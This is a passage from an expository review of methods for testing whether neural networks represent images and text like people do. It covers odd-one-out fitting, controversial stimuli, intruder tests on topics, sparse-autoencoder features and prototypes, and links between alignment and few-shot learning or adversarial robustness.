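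Fitted scores often fail to identify even the type of network that was the source. Avitan and Golan added ten more networks and counted a result as correct if the best-scoring network had the same kind of training objective as the source: labels, images alone, or images with captions. With 4.2 million triplets, fewer than three quarters of the results were correct. The best-scoring network had the same type of architecture as the source about 70% of the time, with only two types to choose from. A ranking of fitted scores is therefore rather weak evidence that one kind of training gives a network more human-like features.

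### Why the wrong network wins

A network can predict its own answers less accurately than another network does. With unlimited data, no other network could do better than the one that produced the answers, because fitting its embeddings to them would recover exactly the transformation that was used. With limited data, the estimated transformation will contain errors. Another network whose original embeddings are already close to the answers needs less adjustment, so it may predict new answers better.

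Avitan and Golan found that these errors were more closely related to how far fitting had changed a network's table of similarities. They measured the change as one minus the correlation between the tables before and after fitting. It was 0.17 for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 0.54 for DINOv2. When fitting to human judgements had changed a network a lot, its answers were easier for other networks to predict, and it was worse at predicting theirs. The size of the transformation did not cause the errors, since recovery was no better when they reduced every network to 500 dimensions, which gave each the same number of adjustable values.

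Before fitting, the similarity tables of different networks typically correlated with one another at 0.2 to 0.5. After fitting, they all resembled the human table, and therefore one another, much more closely. Fitting had removed many of the differences the comparison was meant to detect.

Recovery was also harder when a network's fitted embeddings varied along many dimensions. The researchers measured this with the effective dimensionality,

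$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along dimension $i$. Four dimensions with equal variance give an ED of 4, but if one of them has 97% of the variance and the others 1% each, the ED is barely above 1. After fitting, it was 16 for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 137 for Barlow Twins. A plausible reason for the effect is that a network with more active dimensions has more to re-estimate from the same answers. These are statistical associations among 20 networks, though, so they don't prove what caused the errors.

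When several networks give nearly the same answers after fitting, they may all contain the features people use, or they may represent different features that go together in the images. If they all contain the features people use, it hardly matters if the wrong network comes first. Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that probes fitted to THINGS also help with other images supports this explanation. But with the brown animals and grey tools, a network that represents colour and one that represents kind would both fit the answers perfectly, and neither the fit nor the tie would reveal the difference.

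The exact recovery rates apply only to these networks and the THINGS odd-one-out task, and adding ten networks lowered the best rate to about 70%. The simulations were easier than a real study in one respect, because the source network was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate in a study of people is a human mind. Avitan and Golan therefore treat successful recovery as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy comparison.

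### Giving the fit less freedom

The simplest remedy is to restrict the transformations used in fitting. When Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with more restricted transformations, the source network became easier to identify, but the networks predicted people's answers less accurately. A researcher who selected a method for its predictive accuracy would therefore get the one that is worst at telling networks apart.

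Researchers can choose a fit between no transformation and a full one. Rescaling each number in an embedding separately takes 1,024 adjustable values for a network with 1,024 numbers, compared with more than a million for a full transformation. On the human data, this gave half of the average gain from a full fit. But it assumes the individual numbers are the right units to rescale, which is doubtful if features are spread across many of them. Limiting the transformed embedding to 30 numbers did not reduce accuracy: the 20 networks averaged 55.7%, compared with 55.5% without the limit.

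Avitan and Golan also changed the penalty used in fitting. The usual penalty shrinks the whole transformation towards zero, and if it is too strong, the network's predictions fall to chance. Theirs pulls the transformed embeddings towards the originals, so the network's similarities change only where the answers support a change. The two penalties led to equally good predictions when well tuned. They also suggest forbidding negative values, so that features can't cancel each other out, and limiting reweighting to the amount needed to turn one person's judgements into another's.

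The most cautious choice is not to fit the weights at all. Guo and colleagues did no fitting because they wanted to learn what a network's training alone had produced. But an engineer who relies on unfitted scores might reject a network that has the right features with the wrong weights.

### Choosing items on which the models disagree

A researcher can also keep the scoring simple and change the questions. The brown mallet was useful because the two explanations predicted different answers for it. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) automated the search for such items, which they call controversial stimuli, and tested them on judgements of faces.

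Their six networks had the same architecture but different training. Two were trained to identify faces and two to compress and reconstruct them, with one of each pair trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. A fifth was trained to classify objects. The sixth was trained in inverse rendering, which means working out the settings a graphics program used to draw a face, such as the face's shape and the direction of the light.

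The computer started from random synthetic faces and changed them little by little to increase

$$U = \sum_m p(m)\, f\Big(\psi_{m,m} - \max_{m' \neq m} \psi_{m',m}\Big), \qquad f(x) = -e^{-10x}.$$

Here $\psi_{m',m}$ is how well model $m'$ predicts answers simulated from model $m$, and $p(m)$ is the probability, before the experiment, that $m$ is the best model. The difference in brackets is $m$'s lead over its best rival. A lead of 0.1 adds −0.37 to the sum and a deficit of 0.1 adds −2.7, so the search concentrates on cases in which the wrong model would win. To calculate $\psi_{m,m}$, the researchers compared two copies of the same network trained from different random starting values, so a quirk that only one copy had did not improve a face's score.

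The resulting faces made model recovery more accurate in simulations, especially with noisy answers. The researchers then tested three groups of 30 people. One group saw random pairs of faces, another saw pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, and the third saw the controversial pairs. Each person arranged six pairs at a time on a line from identical to maximally different. No network was clearly better than all the others on the first two sets. On the wide-range set, people agreed closely and all six networks came near the noise ceiling, so a researcher with only that set could have concluded that any of them was a good model of face perception. On the controversial pairs, inverse rendering beat the other five networks, and it did so again on a second set.

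Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the winning model had an advantage because it had learned to reverse the graphics program that produced the test faces. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 864 people and three kinds of faces, including photorealistic ones from a different generator.

| Faces | Best models on random pairs | Best models on controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
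| Synthetic, from the front | no clear differences | all except the two that learned to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces |
| Synthetic, from varied angles | inverse rendering; identification (synthetic); reconstruction (photographs) | inverse rendering; reconstruction (photographs) |
| Photorealistic | identification (photographs) | identification (photographs); object classification |

Controversial pairs usually widened the differences between models without changing their order. But the model that best matched people's judgements depended on the kind of face. When the researchers pooled all the results, models trained for inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object classification were statistically tied. The layer that best matched people was in the middle of the network for faces seen from the front and among the last layers for photorealistic faces. Guo and colleagues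 conclude that no single layer of these networks corresponds to the representation behind people's judgements.

All six models also fell short of the ceiling, and by more on controversial pairs than on random ones. A network that does badly on controversial pairs may still do well on ordinary faces. Golan and colleagues compare the method to a magnifying glass and advise using these scores only to compare models. The method also depends on which models a researcher thinks to include. If every candidate confused height with elbow angle, a search for robot movements on which the candidates disagree would find one that separates the two only by chance.

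### A test on unusual images

Controversial images can also expose differences between models and people that ordinary images hide. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used them to test image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make an ordinary classifier mistake a dog for something else. Adversarial training makes a classifier resist such changes, and earlier studies had found that it also makes networks more like biological vision in some respects, so one might expect these classifiers to be unusually human-like. The experiment concerns categorisation, not similarity, but it addresses the same inference from matching answers to matching features.

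The researchers took four such classifiers, which label between 71% and 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, and used an image generator to make pictures that the classifiers labelled differently. For each picture, they chose two classifiers and assigned each a different category, such as lion and container ship. A search program then adjusted the picture until each classifier gave its assigned category with high confidence. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people chose between the two categories for some of the pictures, with ten people judging each one.

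Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices at about the chance rate (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be about 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, a person can agree with only one of them. But one classifier could have scored well above the others, and none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched about 86% of the choices, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%.

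A fairer estimate for adversarially trained classifiers comes from 17 that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, while the human noise ceiling was between 85.9% and 88.1%. The mismatch was greater than ordinary disagreement between people, since two people agreed on a picture 81.3% of the time on average, but a classifier and a person agreed only 67.3% of the time. Neither a classifier's size nor its resistance to small changes predicted how well it matched people.

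So classifiers can label ordinary photographs correctly and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from people. It is harder to say how often this would matter in practice, because a search program chose these pictures for being hard to classify, and ordinary photographs rarely show anything halfway between, say, a lion and a container ship. The results also can't be converted into similarity scores, since people may use features differently when naming a thing than when comparing it with others.

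### Comparing one dimension at a time

Another approach is to replace the single score with a comparison of the features themselves. Knowing that a dog is more like a cow than a car doesn't reveal whether people are responding to life, size, shape or something else, as Mahner and colleagues note in their paper on factorising similarities. Their method looks for a table $W$, with one row per item and one column per dimension, such that

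$$S \approx WW^{\top}, \qquad W \geq 0,$$

where $S$ is the table of pairwise similarities. Two items are similar if they both have high values on the same dimensions. Because no value can be negative, one dimension can't cancel another, which usually makes the dimensions easier to interpret.

Separating the dimensions can reveal a feature that an overall comparison would miss. To test whether real-world size matters to people, Mahner and colleagues compare size with the dimension that fits it best. RSA would instead correlate a table of size similarities with the whole of $S$, which also reflects every other feature. In simulations with known features, their method detected the right ones in much noisier data than RSA could, especially when those features contributed little to overall similarity. But the simulations used the true number of dimensions, which a researcher with real data has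 to estimate. If the estimate is too high, some of the extra dimensions may look meaningful even though they reflect only noise.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compared people with the classifier VGG-16 in this way. The researchers matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. A few pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. The researchers then looked for images that scored high on one dimension of a pair but low on the other. Some animals scored high on the human dimension for animals but low on the network's. Cages and mesh also scored high on the network's dimension, perhaps because many of VGG-16's training photos showed animals behind wire. Similarly, the network's dimension for string included other things, possibly because they were thin and curved.

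The usual tools for inspecting networks had not revealed this problem. Heat maps showed that each of the network's dimensions responded to sensible parts of an image, and pictures generated to score highest on a dimension fitted the label people had given it. Such tools show what a dimension responds to most, so they can easily miss the cages among the animals.

The researchers also tested which dimensions determined each choice. They calculated the probability of the chosen odd one out, removed one dimension, and calculated it again. The animals and tools show how this works. Suppose the person's only dimension is "animal" and the machine's only dimension is "brown", and both give the horse and dog a similarity of 4 and every other pair a similarity of 0. With the horse, the dog and the hammer, each would leave out the hammer with a probability of

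$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0 + e^0} \approx 96\%.$$

Removing "animal" reduces the person's probability to a third, but removing it from the machine changes nothing because the machine never had it.

This procedure, applied to 10 million triplets, showed that meaning determined people's choices much more often than appearance did, whereas VGG-16 relied more on appearance or on a mixture of the two. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on quite different dimensions. The odd-one-out score counts all of those triplets as agreement, so this is direct evidence against the third premise, at least for this network.

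However, how much the dimensions reveal depends on the choice of items. For the horse, dog, hammer and spanner, the person and the machine produce identical tables of similarities, so any method that works from those tables will find the same two groups in both. A researcher can then only guess whether to label the groups "animals and tools" or "brown and grey". Adding the mallet makes both the tables and the groups differ between the person and the machine.

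Using several photographs of each kind of object can separate the kind of object from many other features at once. Mahner and colleagues studied 162 vision networks using 12 photographs of each kind of object in the THINGS database. A dimension of a network's representation should have similar values for all 12 if it follows the kind of object, but should vary among them if it follows colour or viewpoint. Differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variation in the tenth of dimensions that the networks shared most widely, and about 29% in the tenth they shared least.

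The link between shared dimensions and people's choices held even when the researchers controlled for how closely each network's dimensions followed the kind of object. They also examined nine networks retrained on human similarity judgements, and in eight of them the retraining had made the dimensions more typical of networks in general. An engineer might therefore have more confidence in a feature that many networks share. But networks often learn from similar collections of photographs, so they may also share a confounded feature, such as wire mesh counted as part of an animal.

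## Showing people the groups a machine has made

The tests described so far check whether a machine reproduces people's answers. Researchers can also start with the machine's groups. In an intruder test, they take several items that the machine represents as alike, add one from outside the group, and ask people to find it. If people usually succeed, the group is probably based on something they can see. If they can only guess, the machine has grouped the items by something people don't notice, or by nothing consistent.

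An intruder test looks much like an odd-one-out question, but the machine's grouping determines the right answer. For example, the coffee robot's network might represent the mug's height, its distance from the laptop, the angle of the elbow, and a jumble of joint positions with no visible meaning. A linear probe fitted to the owner's similarity answers could give the last two no weight, and the robot would get an excellent score. An intruder test examines each feature separately, and nobody needs to suspect a feature in advance. If the owner saw four movements with a sharply bent elbow and one with a straight arm, they would find the outsider, and might be surprised that the robot represents elbow angle at all. If the movements were grouped by the jumble, the owner would have to guess.

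But the owner's success with the elbows shows only that people can see the feature, not that they care about it. An intruder test also can't reveal which features a machine lacks. A network that represented only elbow angle would pass easily, whereas odd-one-out questions about varied movements would show that it ignores height and the laptop. So the forward test is better at finding missing features, and the reverse test at finding unfamiliar extra ones.

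### Words that don't belong

The best-known version of the test comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in a large collection of documents. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word, and the program treats every document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it was not trained on, and assumed that the topics meant something. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption with a task called word intrusion.

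For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder that was improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second condition kept people from rejecting a word just because it was rare. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick out the apple. Given car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess. The score for a topic, called model precision, is

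$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega),$$

where $\omega$ is the intruder, $i_s$ is the word that person $s$ chose, and $S$ is the number of people. Guessing would give about 0.17. Eight online workers judged each set.

A failure can show what is wrong with a group. One model put "taxis" in a topic with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the outsider.

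Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. Models that predicted new documents better tended to have topics that made less sense to people. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best and did worst on word intrusion.

Its statistical lead was modest, since it had the highest likelihood in only three of the six comparisons. Its questions may also have been harder because, as Chang and colleagues point out, an intruder from one topic can fit well into a closely related one. But the trend lines also sloped downwards within each type of model, so a better statistical fit did not guarantee clearer topics.

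### Text that activates the same feature

Researchers now apply the same test to features inside language models. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is active on only some pieces of text, and those pieces form a group.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two main ways of judging such features both have a language model describe each feature and measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active. A low score may therefore reflect a poor description rather than an obscure feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) left out the description and returned to using intruders.

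They showed four short passages that activated a feature and one that activated only other features. The four passages came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activity, so that strong and weak examples were not mixed. For 56 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the most active tenth. Guessing would give 20%. If people either recognise the intruder or guess, they recognised it in

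$$\frac{0.65 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} \approx 56\%$$

of cases. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, so the result needs repeating with people who don't know the method. They also gave the task to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked the features much as they did (correlation 0.85), though they usually scored higher. Using a model as the judge makes the test practical for networks with thousands of features.

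However, both kinds of judge may have used a cue that has little to do with the feature. The researchers highlighted the words that activated the feature in the four genuine passages, but highlighted words at random in the intruder. A judge could pick out the intruder by its arbitrary-looking highlights without working out what the other four passages had in common. Highlighting the words that activated one of the intruder's own features would remove this cue.

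Groups made only from a feature's strongest examples can also make it look more consistent than it is. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the same feature, but four came from the most active tenth and one from the least active tenth. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, picked out the weak example 51% of the time, so for many features weak and strong activity evidently don't mean quite the same thing.

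### Pictures that a classifier treats as alike

Some image classifiers are designed so that similar examples explain their labels. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches stored from its training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and wing bars resemble those in the stored patches. The designers wanted this reasoning to agree with how people describe their own thinking, and for that people need to see the same resemblances.

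*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this on photographs of birds. Participants saw a prototype beside the part of the photograph that the classifier had matched with it, and rated how similar the two looked, rather than looking for an outsider. The paper tested ProtoPNet and also ProtoTree, which reaches its answer by checking for one prototype after another. Each study had 50 participants.

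For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the classifier's similarity scores was 0.06, so people saw almost none of the likeness it had calculated. The evidence on ProtoPNet is much weaker. Its scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, which were −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies. They treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because the closest match has rank 1. Neither value was statistically significant, but the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) imply that each correlation was based on only about ten data points. A correlation of −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement that the study was too small to confirm.

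*HIVE* also shows why it is better to give people a test they can fail than to ask whether an explanation convinces them. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 73% of its correct predictions, but also 54% of its wrong ones. In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. Even when the classifier had been right, they chose correctly only 55% of the time with ProtoPNet and 34% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

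The way the patches were displayed may have caused some of the mismatch. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that *HIVE* marked patches with rectangles, which can include part of a bird when the classifier was responding to the background. They outlined the region that activated the prototype most instead. They also consider fine-grained ratings unreliable, and argue for separately testing whether people can recognise what a prototype shows and whether the prototype resembles the matched part of a new photograph.

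A single matched pair also leaves it unclear which feature a classifier is comparing. If it matches one blue wing with another, the feature could be colour or shape. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this in *This Looks Like Those* by showing several patches for each prototype. If the patches vary in shape but are all the same shade of blue, colour becomes the likelier explanation. For the same reason, intruder tests benefit from showing several members of a group.

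### Six vision models compared

The largest recent comparison, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), asked people to locate and name a machine's features instead of finding an outsider. It covered six vision models. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which engineers train on very large collections and reuse for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

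The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to a model's classification, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps showing where it was active, and an image generated to activate it as much as possible.

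Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A location score of 50 means the activity there was average for the photograph, and 100 means it was the highest. Other participants described the feature in a short phrase. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the photographs (plausibility), and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

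| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on location, plausibility and agreement. Descriptions scored about 0.19 for plausibility even when paired with photographs of an unrelated feature, so the differences in the plausibility column are larger than they look. People felt most confident about DINOv2, yet they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were.

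Colin and colleagues then looked for model properties that correlated with these scores. The table gives rank correlations across the six models, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

| Property of the model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing images into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which parts belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
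| Using the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Agreement with people on THINGS similarity | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Agreement with people on fine visual similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Activity confined to small areas | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |

No measure of task performance correlated significantly with how well people understood the features. But the models that agreed best with people about broad similarity, as measured with THINGS, had features that people could locate and name. Agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference. So for broad categories, the forward and reverse tests ranked these models in a similar order.

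With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.81 to reach significance, so even −0.77 falls short. Colin and colleagues describe performance and interpretability as uncorrelated, but their data are also compatible with better classifiers having features that are harder to understand.

The correlations with THINGS are only just significant, and adding a seventh model could weaken them. In a second dataset with broad comparisons, they were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that with only six models, it is difficult to separate properties that occur together. A model whose features are confined to small areas may be easier to understand for that reason alone, and may also happen to score well on THINGS. Colin and colleagues suggest training models on odd-one-out answers to make their features clearer, but did not try it.

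### Matching features between two machines

People can also check whether two networks have a feature in common. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) develops an automatic score for this and tests it against human judgement. Participants saw a reference set of images that strongly activated a feature in one network, then chose which of two sets from another network resembled it more. One set came from the supposedly matching feature and the other from a random feature.

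| Features compared | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| From networks whose features had not been matched | 51.7% |
| Matched, but with a low automatic score | 58.6% |
| Matched, with a high automatic score | 66.5% |

The first row is close to the 50% expected from guessing, as it should be, because there was no real match to find. The difference between the other two rows supports the automatic score. After allowing for differences between participants and features, the odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with a high score (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81).

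Even so, people chose the wrong set in a third of the questions about supposedly good matches. The results varied much more between features than between participants, so the average probably combines some obvious matches with others that people could not see. The 2,063 answers came from eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers. Dhimoila and colleagues also caution that the result does not show that every selected feature means what it appears to.

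### Finding the outsider for the wrong reason

The main objection to all these tests is that, when features are confounded, people may spot the outsider by a different feature from the one the machine used. If a machine groups brown animals by their colour and the outsider is a grey hammer, most people will pick the hammer because it isn't an animal.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) found likely cases of this in ProtoPNet. One of its prototypes showed a bird's red, webbed feet. The classifier responded mainly to the red, though a person would probably assume that the webbing mattered most. With another prototype, which seemed to represent a red eye, the classifier was matching the dark and light stripes around the eye.

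People can also succeed by elimination, without understanding the group. In an older test, participants saw images that strongly activated part of a network and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the feature, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, evidently because they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples.

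Accounting for baselines can change which network ranks higher. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its own. Colin and colleagues asked people to click and describe in their main study because neither task has wrong options that people could eliminate.

An untrained network provides another baseline. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) showed people 24 images that activated one part of a network either very strongly or very weakly, and asked which of two further sets they resembled. Guessing would give 50%. People were right 87% of the time with a network that had learned from 10,000 unlabelled images, 96% with a conventional classifier, and 68% with an untrained network. Random connections still respond to some visible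 properties of images, so almost half of the 37-point lead over guessing for the network trained on unlabelled images can be explained without learning.

Even a clear pattern may depend on where the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. But among sentences from Wikipedia, its strongest examples were about dated historical events, and among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

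Two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of sets drawn at random, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. Yet they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A coherent group of examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron stands for a specific concept. Repeating an intruder test with examples from several sources would expose many such illusions.

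Choosing the outsider carefully helps to identify the feature that defines the group. A grey wolf among brown animals is an outsider only if colour matters, so a person who looks just for animals cannot find it. If the machine groups by kind, it will include the wolf in the group, and the researcher will see that the wolf can't serve as an outsider.

A more direct check is to change one property and observe the machine's response. Nauta and colleagues altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and calculated the importance of each property as

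$$\phi = g - \hat{g},$$

where $g$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score between the prototype and the original photograph, and $\hat{g}$ is the score after the change. If the match with the red, webbed feet fell from 3.0 to 1.2 when the hue changed, but only to 2.8 when the shape was distorted, hue would have an importance of 1.8 and shape only 0.2. The method has limits, because smoothing away texture can also blur a shape, and it tests only properties that somebody thought to alter.

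Intruder tests can suggest which properties to alter. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot looks at four movements from one group and describes them as the ones that keep the mug low. An engineer can then feed the network the same arm movements with a lower table, which changes the mug's height above the table but leaves the elbow as it was. If the feature's activity doesn't change, the owner's description was wrong, and the engineer can test the elbow next.

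## Does the score predict how a machine does on real tasks?

The fourth premise is that agreement on the proxy task carries over to real tasks and new items. If this is true, the maker of the coffee robot could choose the vision network with the best similarity score and expect it to work better in a kitchen.

Researchers can compare many existing networks and check whether those with higher scores also do better at other tasks. A correlation may be enough for a manufacturer who only wants to choose among finished networks. But training on more varied images may improve both a network's agreement with people and its object recognition, without either causing the other. A manufacturer who wants to improve a network by training it on people's similarity judgements therefore needs an experiment that changes the network's agreement with people and measures the effect on other tasks.

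### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked whether networks that agree with people need fewer labelled examples to learn a new category (few-shot learning). They began with a theory about a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Alice sees a new object that Bob can't see, and she can only tell him things like "it is closer to the cat than to the candelabra". Bob uses each comparison to narrow down the object's place in his own representation. If the two represent the known objects differently, some of her comparisons mislead him.

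The theory treats this as a noisy line that reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triplets on which Alice and Bob disagree. Each answer then carries only

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and Bob needs at least $1/C$ times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. That is 1.9 times as many at 90% agreement, 5.3 times at 75% and 34 times at 60%. At 50% he learns nothing. Below 50% the number falls again, because if Bob knows that most answers are reversed, he can turn them round. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with good learning at both high and low agreement.

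To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how well 491 networks trained on ImageNet agreed with people's ratings of pairs of images. They then trained simple classifiers on each network's embeddings, using 1 to 80 labelled examples per category from a different collection of photographs. The five networks that agreed best with people learned best however many examples were used. They also did best on three sets of difficult images.

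| Images to classify | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that networks tend to get wrong | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The least aligned networks did better than moderately aligned ones, as the theory suggests. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary. They add that when high alignment is impractical, it may be better not to aim for alignment at all.

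The theory and the data fit less closely than this suggests. The low point in the theory is at 50% agreement, but the middle group in the experiment is the five networks nearest the average. The two match only if an average network agrees with people about half the time. A network that reversed most human answers would also be strange, since it would have to place cats nearer to candelabras than to dogs. The good results at the low end have a simpler possible explanation. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so their training may have helped them in a way unrelated to alignment.

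The table also does not account for some networks being better classifiers in general. Across all 491 networks, after correcting for ImageNet accuracy, a network's distance from average alignment correlated at only 0.15 to 0.24 with its accuracy on the difficult images, which accounts for 2% to 6% of the remaining variation. Alignment was a better predictor of how well a network learned from a single example, accounting for about 20% of the variation. This link weakened as the images became less like those that people had judged. It was weaker for grey pictures of clothing than for photographs of objects, and weakest for handwritten digits. A manufacturer may therefore learn little from ratings of ordinary photographs about how a network will handle images from a camera on a robot's wrist.

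### Resistance to attack

The tiny image changes that mislead a classifier don't fool people, so one might expect more human-like networks to resist such attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library of comparisons with biological vision. The benchmarks use brain recordings, people's behaviour in recognition experiments, and performance on tasks such as classifying distorted images, rather than similarity judgements, so the results are only indirect evidence about the fourth premise.

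The researchers attacked each network with four methods at three strengths, changing no pixel by more than one of 255 steps of brightness. Average agreement with brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average agreement with human behaviour accounted for 7% at the weakest strength and had no significant link with accuracy at the other two. At those two strengths, many of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy. The best single predictors concerned texture and shape, such as whether a network names an object by its shape when the two conflict. With 106 benchmarks, about five would pass the usual test of significance by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the strongest predictors had a common theme.

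This doesn't contradict Sucholutsky and Griffiths, whose difficult photographs were natural and unaltered. But it does mean that "robust" covers several abilities, and that a network can have one without another.

Sometimes the correlation is negative. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared networks with human ratings of distorted images. Larger networks, longer training and stronger regularisation usually improve classification, but here they reduced agreement with people. The kind of judgement matters here too, as it did for Colin and colleagues, who found that agreement about broad similarity was correlated with having features that people could understand, but agreement about fine detail was not.

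### How AligNet retrains a network

The largest experiment that changes alignment directly is in Muttenthaler and colleagues' work on abstraction levels, where they retrained the networks with a method called AligNet. When the paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that correcting the networks' differences from people "improves their robustness and ability to generalize".

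The 4.7 million human answers in THINGS cover only 1,854 photographs, too few for retraining a network with 87 million parameters. The AligNet researchers therefore used those answers to build a model that produces similarity judgements, and used it to generate answers for many more images.

The judge, or teacher, is a large version of SigLIP. The researchers fitted a linear transformation with an added constant to its embeddings, much like the linear probes in the earlier comparisons, but with two changes. They fitted it to the estimated probability of each answer rather than to one person's answer, so the teacher also learned which questions people disagree on. They also added a penalty that kept the transformation close to a plain rescaling, so that near neighbours among the images would stay near neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against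 a ceiling of about 67%.

Next, the teacher sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into clusters. A computer then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave the probability that each image was the odd one out.

The last step is to retrain other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. If the teacher assigns $p_i$ to option $i$ and the student assigns $q_i$, the loss for one triplet is

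$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

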